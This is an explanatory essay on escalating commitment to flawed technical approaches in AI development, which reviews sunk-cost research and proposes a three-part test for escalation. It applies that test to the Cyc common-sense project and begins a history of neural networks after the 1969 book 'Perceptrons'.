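# Escalating commitment to technical approaches with known defects in AI development

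## What escalating commitment is, and how to tell it from sensible persistence

Escalating commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, for reasons other than its future prospects. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, in simulated investment decisions, public works, company mergers and software projects. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers often learn of a serious defect in a technical approach and keep building with it. Some are escalating, while others have weighed the odds and made a reasonable bet, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart for years.

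Much of the research concerns sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. In textbook economics, the rule is to ignore sunk costs and compare only the costs and benefits still to come. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides to stay at home, but the friend insists on going so that his $12 won't be wasted, even though he can't recover the money either way.

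Politicians reason like the friend, or at least expect voters to. When the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Denton argued that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". His argument left out what the waterway would be worth once finished. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senator may have had other motives, but he evidently expected the sunk cost to persuade people.

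### The founding experiments

Research on escalating commitment began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976). Staw had 240 business students play an executive dividing money between two parts of an imaginary company. Some students chose which part to back, while others inherited someone else's choice. Staw then showed them results in which the chosen part had done well or badly, and asked them to allocate more money. Students whose own choice had done badly put more new money into it than students whose own choice had done well. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) summarizes the early research as showing that, after bad news, people gave more to a failing investment if they, rather than a colleague, had made the original decision.

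The usual explanation is self-justification: to stop would be to admit a mistake, and a person who made the mistake has more to admit.

Later attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants instead put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that failure alongside a mixed result from 2022. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support. Personal responsibility is therefore a plausible cause of escalation, but the original experiment is not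 strong enough evidence on its own.

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of sunk cost itself in ten experiments. Nine were questionnaires for students. The other took place at the Ohio University Theater, where the first 60 people to ask for a 1982–1983 season ticket were randomly charged the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. The seller described the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people buying as couples, then collected colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance to see who had come.

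Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with a $2 discount and 3.29 for those with a $7 discount. All of them held the same booklet of tickets and had been assigned their price at random, so a play should have been worth the same to each group.

The experiment is famous partly because it used real money and real behaviour, and the effect lasted six months. But the result is rather fragile. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18 tickets). Even the early difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. The price paid was not a significant factor in the overall analysis. The final sample had only 54 people, so the experiment should not be given much weight.

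The questionnaire about an unfinished aircraft gave a far larger effect. Students imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. In a separate group of 60, who faced the same rival but had not yet started a project, only 10 would have spent $1 million on the idea.

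Because a $1 million plane might have sounded shoddy, Arkes and Blumer ran the second version again with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 agreed to spend it. Neither comparison is perfect, since $10 million is also a much bigger outlay than the last tenth of a budget, but 85% versus 17% is a large gap for these flaws to explain. The scenario also doesn't separate how much the company has spent from how close it is to finishing, a difference that becomes important in the evidence from real projects.

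Students who had already "invested" were also more hopeful, putting the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, against 34% among those with nothing invested. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision to continue or followed from it. Either way, people who have already invested may sincerely believe they are judging a project by its prospects.

Arkes and Blumer argue that past spending sways decisions because people hate to look wasteful. They asked students about the owner of a printing company who has just bought either new delivery trucks or a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers him a press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than his current one and costs about half as much to run. If he had bought trucks, 49 of 64 students would accept the offer, but only 43 of 81 would if he had bought a press, although the proportional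 improvement was the same. Some who declined said he already had a good, new, expensive press. The sunk cost made a better replacement less attractive, which is perhaps closer to how technical organisations get stuck than the half-built aeroplane is.

Training in economics did not help students ignore sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer asked students which ski trip they would take if they had paid $100 for one to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then found that both fell on the same weekend. In an economics class that had covered sunk costs that term, 20 of 61 students chose Michigan, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

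This question doesn't isolate the effect of sunk cost, though. In another version, the person has won the choice of trips in a radio contest and has spent nothing, yet 44 of 86 students still chose the $100 trip. Some respondents probably took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the story told them about their own preferences. Past spending can look like evidence of quality, sometimes correctly.

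### Evidence from organisations

Students answering questionnaires have nothing at stake, unlike the people running a software project. In 1992 California's Department of Social Services began a statewide child support system under a $75.5 million contract with Lockheed Martin, due for completion by September 1995. The project ran over budget and the procurement went badly, but the state continued until November 1997, when its chief information officer cancelled the project. The state had spent $100 million directly, and estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345 million.

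Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information-systems auditors about projects that had escalated and others that had not. Their results suggest that 30% to 40% of information-systems projects escalate to some degree. The auditors judged that the escalated projects did worse on implementation, budget and schedule.

They also compared four theories of why commitment escalates. According to self-justification theory, which Staw's experiment was based on, people continue in order to prove to themselves and others that they are competent. In agency theory, a manager knows more about the project than the people he works for, and its closure would hurt his career, so he keeps it going with their money.

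In prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of *x* feels like −√*x*. In the football example, let the cold be as bad as losing $12, so that it feels like −3.5, and let the pleasure of the game be +3.5. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent, because going and staying home both come to zero. The friend who bought his ticket already counts the $12 he paid as a loss. If he stays home, he feels −3.5. If he goes, the cold brings his loss to the equivalent of $24, which feels like −4.9, and the game raises the total to about −1.4, so he goes. The cold is just as bad for him, but it adds less to how his loss feels because he has already lost $12. This explanation doesn't require him to feel responsible for anything.

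The last theory, approach-avoidance theory, treats a project as a conflict between the wish to reach a goal and the wish to escape the cost of pursuing it. The wish to reach the goal grows as the goal gets closer. This produces the completion effect, the tendency to continue because a project seems nearly finished, whatever it has cost.

Measures from all four theories helped to distinguish the escalated projects from the rest. Those based on the completion effect did so best, classifying over 70% of both kinds correctly. This is a problem for software, where a project can be nearly finished for years. It also suggests that part of what looks like a sunk cost effect, including the choice of the 41 students who wanted to finish their aeroplane, comes from being close to completion.

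The survey relied on auditors to judge which projects had escalated without good reason, and knowing how the projects ended may have influenced some of them. A model that classifies projects well also does not prove that the completion effect caused the escalation, since managers of a troubled project have a strong incentive to describe it as almost done.

Management researchers usually sort the causes of escalation into features of the project, the psychology of the person deciding, social pressure, and the structure of the organisation. For example, a project's payoff may always be some way off, its leader may fear losing face, and departments and careers may depend on its continuing. These causes add to each other, so one alone seldom explains a particular case.

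The effect of past spending is hard to isolate in real firms, because people who paid more for a thing usually wanted it more to begin with. Guenzel's working paper *In Too Deep* (2020) gets around this by studying mergers in which the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. Weeks or months can pass before such a deal closes, and the buyer ends up paying more in dollars for the same business if the stock market as a whole rises in that time, or less if it falls. The difference is unrelated to the business or the skill of the manager who bought it.

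Guenzel collected 558 such acquisitions by American public companies since 1980 and tracked which ones the buyers later sold off. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these accidental cost changes reduced the rate of later divestiture by 8–9%. Market movements that could not have changed the price, either because they came after the deal closed or because the contract fixed the price in dollars, had no such effect. The link between cost and divestiture weakened by 30–50% once the chief executive who made the acquisition had left. This gives Staw's idea about personal responsibility some of the support that the laboratory replications have not provided.

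Guenzel's model of the manager fits on one line. Let *P* be what another firm would pay for the business, *W* what it is worth to its present owner, and *C* what the owner originally paid. The manager sells only if

*P* − *W* > *κC*

where *κ* measures how much the old price bothers him. A manager who ignores sunk costs has *κ* = 0 and sells whenever somebody else values the business more. Say that *P* is 100, *W* is 90 and *κ* is 0.1. If the firm paid 80, the manager sells, since 10 is more than 8. If it paid 120 he keeps the business, since 10 is less than 12, and the firm forgoes a gain of 10 for no reason connected with the future. Guenzel estimates that holding on in this way was costly: between the date when a firm would otherwise have sold and the date when it did, its shares returned 3.8% less than expected.

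An effect of 8–9% is much smaller than any in the aeroplane questionnaire. Sunk costs seem to bias chief executives, but most of their decisions to keep or sell would have been the same without the bias. This is a good reason not to assume escalation whenever an organisation sticks with something troubled.

### When going on is reasonable

Guenzel mentions older research on professional basketball, in which teams stuck with players they had picked early in the draft. This looks like a sunk cost effect, but slow learning from a good starting opinion would produce the same behaviour. A team picks a player early because it thinks highly of him, and a few poor games are not much reason to change its mind.

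The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that past spending can carry information about what further spending will achieve. If so, the textbook rule to ignore sunk costs is too simple, because what people learned by spending the money may count for or against continuing.

Suppose each attempt at something costs 10, and the first success pays 60 and ends the attempts. Judged on its own, another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is better than one in six.

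Suppose first that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible before any attempt is made (a uniform prior). If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of *n* failures followed by a success averages 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures, which is 1/(*n* + 2). This chance falls with each failure because each one is evidence that the task is difficult.

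Suppose instead that the prize is certainly in one of six equally likely places, and that each attempt is a search of one place. After *n* failures, 6 − *n* places are left, so the next attempt has a 1/(6 − *n*) chance of success. The chance rises with each failure because each failure rules out a place.

| Failures so far | Already spent | Unknown success rate: chance on next attempt | Expected gain from it | Six places: chance on next attempt | Expected gain from it |
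|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 20 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/3 | 10 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1/4 | 5 | 1/4 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 1/5 | 2 | 1/3 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 1/7 | −1.4 | 1 | 50 |

After four failures, both searchers have spent 40 and found nothing, so their spending and results alone can't show which of them should stop. The one with the unknown success rate should stop because going on gains nothing, while the one with two places left should clearly continue.

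It is rarely obvious whether persisting with a real project is sensible, and people who have already spent a lot on one would like to believe that it is. Suppose a prize worth 60 may be in one of six equally likely places, each of which costs 10 to search. A single search breaks even when its chance of success is one in six. If there is only an even chance at the start that the prize exists, the chance that the next search succeeds is 1/8 after four failures and 1/7 after five. It never reaches one in six, so the search was not worth starting. If the searcher is 80% sure at the start that the prize exists, the whole search is worth 8 on average and she should see it through. Disputes about whether to persist with a technical approach are often about how likely it is that the prize exists.

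There is a partial check on wishful thinking. A person who really is searching six places can name them in advance, and can say after each failure which one is now off the list. Somebody who can only report that the team has learned a lot is probably in the other situation. Arkes and Blumer discuss an everyday case that passes the check: a person who has waited a long time for a bus may sensibly keep waiting, because the wait makes it likelier that the bus will come soon. (This assumes that the bus is running.)

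Persistence can also be sensible because it keeps a possibility open. The management researchers O'Brien and Folta make this argument about firms that stay in an uncertain market: a firm that leaves loses an investment it would have to make again to return. Suppose keeping a team together for a year costs 5, and by the end of that year the whole field will know whether the team's approach works. The approach has a 30% chance of working, in which case it is worth 50. Rebuilding the team would cost 40. Keeping the team is worth 0.3 × 50 − 5, or 10. Disbanding it and rebuilding only if the approach works is worth 0.3 × (50 − 40), or 3. So the team should stay, even if it produces nothing useful this year. If rebuilding cost only 5, disbanding would be worth 13.5 and would be the better choice.

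Economists call this option value. It depends only on future costs, so counting it is consistent with ignoring sunk costs. The option is worth paying for only if starting again later would be expensive and there is some prospect of finding out. An organisation that renews it every year without learning anything pays 5 a year for no benefit.

### A three-part test

All this suggests a fairly demanding standard for calling something escalation. Three conditions have to hold together:

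1. The decision-makers knew of the defect.
2. They invested further in the approach.
3. The prospects and alternatives visible at the time did not justify the further investment.

The condition about knowledge is stricter than the one some researchers use. Keil and colleagues count a project as escalating even when the person in charge doesn't know it is in trouble, because bad news may exist in an organisation without reaching the top. Subordinates may hide it (the mum effect), or superiors may hear it and discount it (the deaf effect). These failures are important, but ignorance and stubbornness need different remedies, and the test concerns people who had both the power to stop or redirect the work and the evidence that it was in trouble. A rumour in the engineering department isn't enough to establish knowledge, but published warnings, the developers' own documents and public admissions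 can be.

Failing to cancel an approach does not by itself count as further investment. An organisation that keeps an approach alive at low cost while it looks for another has not escalated, and may well be de-escalating. De-escalation means reducing, redirecting or ending support for a failing course of action. Keil and colleagues also count redirection as de-escalation, since a team can give up a failing plan without abandoning its goal.

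The condition about justification is the hardest to apply, because every technical approach has defects, and a known defect is a poor reason to abandon one if all the alternatives are worse. Applying it means asking what else was available, what switching would have required, and whether the people involved had specific reasons to expect improvement. The records often don't settle these questions, and then the right conclusion is only that nobody has shown escalation, not that the decision was wise.

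It also matters whose prospects are in question. A company may sell a product whose defect mainly harms its customers or strangers. If the product makes money and is likely to go on doing so, the company may be behaving badly, but it is not putting more money into a losing investment. Explaining the sunk cost fallacy to its managers won't make them stop, because they already understand their position. People who want the company to stop would need to make the defect cost it more.

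Decisions to persist should be judged without hindsight, as the search example shows. The searcher who is rightly 80% sure that the prize exists will, one time in five, spend 60 and find nothing, even though she made no mistake. The searcher with an unknown success rate who insists on a sixth attempt after five failures will succeed one time in seven. In those cases, judging by results would make her decision look worse than his. People also tend to call something escalation only after it has failed, so a collection of notorious failures will make persistence look worse than it is, just as founders' memoirs make it look better. The assessment should rest on what people knew when they decided, what they could have done instead, and how long they had to decide, which matters especially in a fast-moving field.

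### Lock-in and normalisation of deviance

Two other conditions also keep defective approaches in use, and it is easy to confuse them with escalation.

Lock-in is a state in which past choices have made switching so expensive that a worse option persists. Suppose a company has written all its software for one supplier's machines. A better machine comes out, but moving to it would mean rewriting everything and retraining the staff, which would cost more than the company would gain. The managers can ignore what they have already spent and still reasonably decide to stay, because the cost of switching is a future cost. They would be escalating if they refused to move even though the move would pay for itself. People who are escalating often claim to be locked in, so an estimate of the switching cost is more useful than an assertion that it is prohibitive.

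Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets, but as each shuttle came home safely, the damage came to seem acceptable. People who have normalised a fault know about it but no longer regard it as bad news. In escalation, the bad news still troubles people, and they spend more in the hope of putting things right. An organisation that has normalised a fault therefore needs somebody to make people worry about it again, whereas one that is escalating has usually heard the warnings and needs a reason, or a face-saving way, to act on them.

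An organisation can have both problems at once, or move gradually from one to the other. For example, a team may spend heavily on fixing a defect at first and later forget that there was a defect.

### How developers train a model

Most current AI systems that write text or computer code are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training is the process of adjusting these numbers automatically, a little at a time, until the network's output improves by some measure.

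In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text from what came before. Whenever the prediction is off, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more likely. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and many patterns of reasoning, since all of these help with prediction. It can then continue a piece of text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

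Post-training adjusts a model's behaviour with examples, feedback or rewards. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate. They may also use reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each of the model's outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to score higher. To train a model on arithmetic, for instance, a developer could have it attempt the same problem many times, give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and make whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. In other cases, the score depends on people's preferences.

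The reward is only a number, and training reinforces whatever behavior earns it. If the score omits something the developers care about, nothing in the training procedure will make up for the omission. A developer who finds such a gap can correct the score and train again, add another round of training, or release the model and watch for problems. Each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so changing an early choice generally means repeating the work that followed it.

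## Cyc: four decades of writing common sense by hand

Cyc is a project to give a computer common sense by writing it down. Its developers typed facts and rules into a database one at a time, in a logical language, instead of training a network on text. They also wrote programs to draw conclusions from these entries. Douglas Lenat, then a computer scientist at Stanford, started the project in 1984 and led it until he died in 2023.

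Lenat had become known for two programs that used rules of thumb to search for discoveries. AM, from 1976, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules, and arrived at the prime numbers. EURISKO could also produce new rules, and in 1981 it helped Lenat win a tournament of space battles, though he gave himself 60% of the credit. After a good start, both programs produced trivia until Lenat added more rules by hand. He concluded that people avoid this problem because they have an enormous stock of everyday knowledge to draw on. In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall" for lack of common sense.

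Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out the plan in *CYC*. They named two obstacles to building large programs: brittleness, which is failure on problems the builders did not foresee, and the labour of entering knowledge. They expected one large body of general knowledge to remove both. A program whose specialist rules did not cover a problem could fall back on general ones, or on an analogy. New knowledge would become easier to add as the database grew, because the person adding it could copy a similar entry and change the details. For example, if the system already held a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines and a general analogy between war and medicine, it could propose a medical version of the rule and fill in most of it.

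Lenat compared this to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read ordinary text, and from then on it would add most of the rest itself. Eventually it would run experiments to find out things nobody knew.

The team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Most articles were one paragraph long and a paragraph took about a day to encode, so at 200 working days a year the job would take 150 person-years, or seven and a half years for a staff of 20. The team soon decided that it had been encoding the wrong material, because encyclopedias leave out what every reader already knows, which was the knowledge the machine lacked. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies formed in response to Japan's national computing programme, housed the project for its first ten years.

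Lenat knew Cyc was a long shot. Erdem's (2023) obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, quotes him advising anyone offered "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" to take it.

### How it works

Cyc's language is called CycL. Slightly simplified, three of its assertions might be:

1. `(isa Socrates MaleHuman)`: Socrates is a male human.
2. `(genls MaleHuman Human)`: every male human is a human.
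3. `(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`: anything that is human is mortal.

Suppose a user asks for every `?WHO` such that `(Mortal ?WHO)`. Nobody has entered "Socrates is mortal", so the inference engine, the program that draws conclusions, works backwards. It needs to find a human (assertion 3). A male human qualifies (assertion 2), and Socrates is one (assertion 1). The engine returns "Socrates" with the three assertions it used, so the user can check every step.

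Statements about the world can contradict each other. "Socrates is alive" was true in 450 BC and is false now, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction allows a program to prove anything. Cyc's developers therefore put each assertion in a context, which they call a microtheory. One context holds what was true in 450 BC, another holds what is true today, and both inherit the rule about mortality from a more general context. Separate contexts can also hold Christian and Muslim beliefs about Jesus. Many rules are true only by default, so the system can hold that birds fly and withdraw that conclusion for a penguin.

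The computation needed for inference grows quickly as arguments get longer. If each step could use any of ten assertions, there are 1,000 possible three-step chains and 10 billion ten-step chains. Lenat made the problem harder by choosing a very expressive logic, one that can represent statements about other statements, such as what one person thinks another believes. To speed up inference, his team wrote specialised engines that each handle one kind of question. There were two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. By Lenat's account, the team noticed in 2007 that the system ran faster with its most general engine switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off permanently.

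### What people knew was wrong

Entering knowledge was slow, as the founders had said from the beginning. Lenat later estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including testing and debugging. In 2010 Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who had studied a research edition of Cyc, reported that a trained person could need several minutes just to choose the right context for a new fact.

The system was also brittle, the fault it was meant to cure. It once inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because people had entered that bronze stays bronze when it melts but had not thought to enter that statues need their shape. In 2003 a magazine reported that when Cyc was asked how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, it suggested 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. Each gap in its knowledge is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but the number of gaps has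 no obvious limit.

Outsiders seldom got to look for defects in Cyc. The best-known attempt was in 1994, when Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer science professor, visited with a list of questions. He told Stanford Magazine that the system's reasoning and knowledge were weaker than advertised. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, an undated account on a University of New Mexico site, Pratt was impressed by Cyc as an experiment but found it unstable outside a narrow range of prepared behaviour, and never got to ask his questions. *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list post from about 2001, adds that Cyc's coverage seemed less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect. One short session isn't much of a test, and two of these accounts are second-hand, but Lenat could easily have answered them by letting more outsiders question the system.

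Davis and Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to hand-written knowledge, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. A year later Davis wrote that most AI researchers, including many who worked on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. He suggested that Lenat's team choose any task it liked and show that Cyc excelled at it.

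### The moving forecast

Lenat kept predicting when the hand-entry stage would end. The forecasts below come from the 1985 plan, a midterm report and a magazine interview in 1990–91, Lenat (1995), press interviews in 2001, and a talk and interviews in 2015–16.

| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most hand entry done and applications under way from 1993 | Staff were still entering knowledge by hand in 1995 |
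| 1990–91 | Learning mainly by reading from 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts | About 1 million assertions in 1995 |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006, the team's system for turning English text into CycL got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002, 100 million by 2007, all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 | About 15 million assertions in 2015 |
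| 2015–16 | The pump 95% primed and Cyc essentially done | In 2023, people still checked each new assertion by hand |

In 1991 Lenat thought 10 million facts would be enough for Cyc to learn to read, but it passed 10 million by 2015 without doing so. The size of the database is therefore a poor excuse for the failure. When a project reaches its threshold without the promised result, its leaders ought to count that against the theory, but Lenat moved the threshold instead.

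Ambitious projects often run late, so how much should a missed deadline count? Suppose an observer in 1985 gives even odds that hand-written knowledge can ever get a machine learning by itself. If it can, each deadline has a chance *h* of being met. If it can't, none will be. After *m* missed deadlines, the probability that the method works is

(1 − *h*)ᵐ / (1 + (1 − *h*)ᵐ)

With *h* at 60%, one missed deadline lowers the probability from 50% to 29%, and three lower it to 6%. If the forecasts were much looser, with *h* at 30%, one miss lowers it to 41% and three to 26%. These calculations treat the deadlines as independent, which they weren't entirely. If Lenat's dates were never meant to be taken so seriously, as a defender of Cyc can say, they were also no reason to fund the project.

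The labor needed to enter each assertion provides a second check, because the theory was that it would fall as the knowledge base grew. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 archival history, puts the totals at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These are the best figures available, though they rest on what Lenat and his company chose to disclose rather than on audited accounts. They average 15,000 assertions per person-year, compared with 10,000 in 1995, when Lenat reported a million assertions for about 100 person-years. The average therefore rose by half over a quarter of a century, a smaller gain than one would expect if the early hand-entered knowledge had made later entry much faster.

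Liu does find a larger drop in cost later, from about $5 an assertion before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. The knowledge already in Cyc may finally have made it easier to add more. Liu thinks it equally possible that the cost fell because later entries were mostly customers' business rules, which somebody had already written down.

### What Cyc was good for

In January 1995, as MCC wound down, Lenat moved the project into a new company, Cycorp, which found paying customers. Metz (2016) reported in *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its own computer systems and that the US National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats. Cycorp also built a Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and held more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks.

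The best-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of a doctor typing "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and getting back a list with the reasons for each choice. Lenat said the work required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already there. If he was right, this is evidence for one part of the original bet, that general knowledge could be reused in a new field.

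At the clinic and in the terrorism database, Cyc offered several interpretations of a typed question and the user clicked on the right ones, so these uses aren't evidence that Cyc could read. It is also unclear how much its common sense contributed. Some former employees, writing anonymously, suspected that experts were just building specialised solutions inside Cyc, and that some customers could have got most of the benefit from an ordinary database. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague Guha described better spreadsheets and database searches as Cyc's likely short-term uses, and decades later its applications were still of this kind.

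Cycorp nonetheless stayed profitable and free of debt. About half its revenue in its first decade came from the US government, and its employees owned the stock.

### Lenat's defence

Lenat thought critics were wrong to judge Cyc by its number of facts. In a 2017 column for Cognitive World, he compared the 70 billion things Google's search bar "knows" with Cyc's 15 million, and argued that most of Cyc's were general, such as the rule that if you own something, you own all its parts. He was right that one general rule can replace many specific assertions. It would take about 50 million assertions to state, pair by pair, that no two of 10,000 animal species overlap, but a single rule covers them all. So 30 million assertions could amount to a great deal of knowledge, but showing that they do would take an independent test.

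Lenat made his last major argument in a paper with Marcus, who eight years earlier had complained about the lack of evidence. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues that large language models, the systems trained on text that power chatbots, produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each premise. The paper proposes combining the two.

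*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models remain unreliable but points out that Cyc is closed, proprietary and complex, which makes it hard for others to try combining the two. An auditable chain of reasoning is worth having, but it doesn't make the premises complete, as the melted statue shows.

The proposal also gives up much of the 1984 plan, which was for hand-written knowledge to make reading possible. Lenat and Marcus thought that chatbots were often better than Cyc at understanding English, and hoped the chatbots could translate text into CycL. By 2023 Lenat wanted systems that had learned from raw text to do the reading, though he had long dismissed that approach as a search for a "free lunch". Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs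 a lot of knowledge of the world built in. That part of Lenat's view has held up well, but the idea that people had to write the knowledge down first has failed.

Lenat died on 31 August 2023. Cycorp has continued to advertise Cyc, but it withdrew the free version in 2017 and most of the public documentation around the same time. When Liu wrote to ask how large the database was, who ran the company and whether it had tried any standard benchmarks, he got no reply.

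### Was it escalation in 1994?

Cyc easily meets the first two parts of the three-part test, because the team knew that knowledge entry was slow and the system brittle, and Lenat founded a company to carry on. The charge of escalating commitment fails on the third part, which is whether the prospects and alternatives justified continuing.

In 1994, no other approach to AI offered common sense. Expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, worked only in narrow fields. Rodney Brooks and others were building robots that reacted to their surroundings without a central store of knowledge, but these were far from understanding a newspaper. Statistical methods were beginning to replace hand-built ones in machine translation. Research on neural networks had revived, but the networks did not yet show much grasp of everyday life. Lenat used the example "The police arrested the demonstrators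 because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. He argued that word statistics could not settle such questions, and no statistical system of the time could have proved him wrong.

Lenat also had particular reasons for hope. His team had rewritten the system around 1990, and claimed in 1994 that it could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. One missed deadline was not enough reason to abandon a project with a small chance of huge success, and reassembling a trained team and its database would have been expensive. Continuing was a defensible gamble, but Lenat's mistake at this stage was to do so without outside tests, which would have cost little and shown him whether the project was on course.

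### Was it escalation in 2012?

By 2012 Lenat had missed the deadlines of the mid-1990s, 2005 and 2007. His own researchers had measured how badly the system turned English into CycL, and the general inference engine was turned off. It is unclear how much of the detail he understood. In unverified accounts, anonymous former employees described programmers hand-coding answers the night before a demonstration without telling him, so that he believed the system had worked them out. But he knew that the system was not yet learning by itself, because he kept forecasting that it would.

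The alternatives to Cyc had also changed. Google was translating web pages using statistics from enormous collections of text. IBM's Watson, which combined text search with statistical scoring, had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. MIT's Open Mind Common Sense project was gathering everyday facts from thousands of volunteers, and neural networks were starting to win image recognition competitions. None of these had solved common sense, but outsiders could measure the progress of several of them on public tests, and Cyc had no comparable record.

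ABBYY, a software firm in a similar position, did change course. It had spent more than $80 million on a translation system that, like Cyc, converted sentences into a universal language of concepts. By the early 2010s its managers had decided that they could not compete with Google's statistical translation, and they put the database they had built to other uses.

Lenat continued, and the database doubled from about 15 million assertions in 2015 to 30 million in 2022. Some of this was ordinary business, since customers were paying for Cyc. But Lenat had said in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved it in the direction it needed to go. That half, the work meant to produce a machine that learns for itself, had met all three conditions by 2012. The decision to continue was also unusually well protected from challenge. Guenzel found that past costs had less influence once the executive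 responsible had left, but Lenat, Cycorp's founder, never left, and the company had no outside shareholders to question him.

In 2012, Cycorp would have done better to keep selling the database but stop entering general knowledge until an outside test showed that adding more helped. It may have come close to this in 2016, when Lenat told MIT Technology Review that most of what remained to be added was specific to fields such as finance or oncology. He said that Cyc was done and didn't describe this as de-escalation.

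## Neural networks after 1969: persistence that paid

When Lenat started Cyc in 1984, most AI researchers had long since given up on neural networks. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) had proved that the simplest kind of network could not do some easy tasks. They also guessed, wrongly, that more complicated networks would be a dead end. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all AI, so if the field had followed a rule of dropping any approach with a proven defect, it would have lost its most successful idea.

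### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented the perceptron to the press in 1958. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded his work. His first machine, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors connected to 512 "association units", each of which took signals from at most 40 sensors. Each of eight output units multiplied each signal from the association units by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold.

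Only these last weights could change in training. If an output unit stayed off when it should have been on, the training procedure raised the weights on the active signals. If the unit came on when it should have stayed off, the procedure lowered them. Rosenblatt's group proved that this procedure would eventually find weights that produced the correct outputs, provided such weights existed.

At the press demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the machine could not have told those squares from triangles of about the same size. It sorted images by how much they overlapped on the sensor grid and took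 no account of shape.

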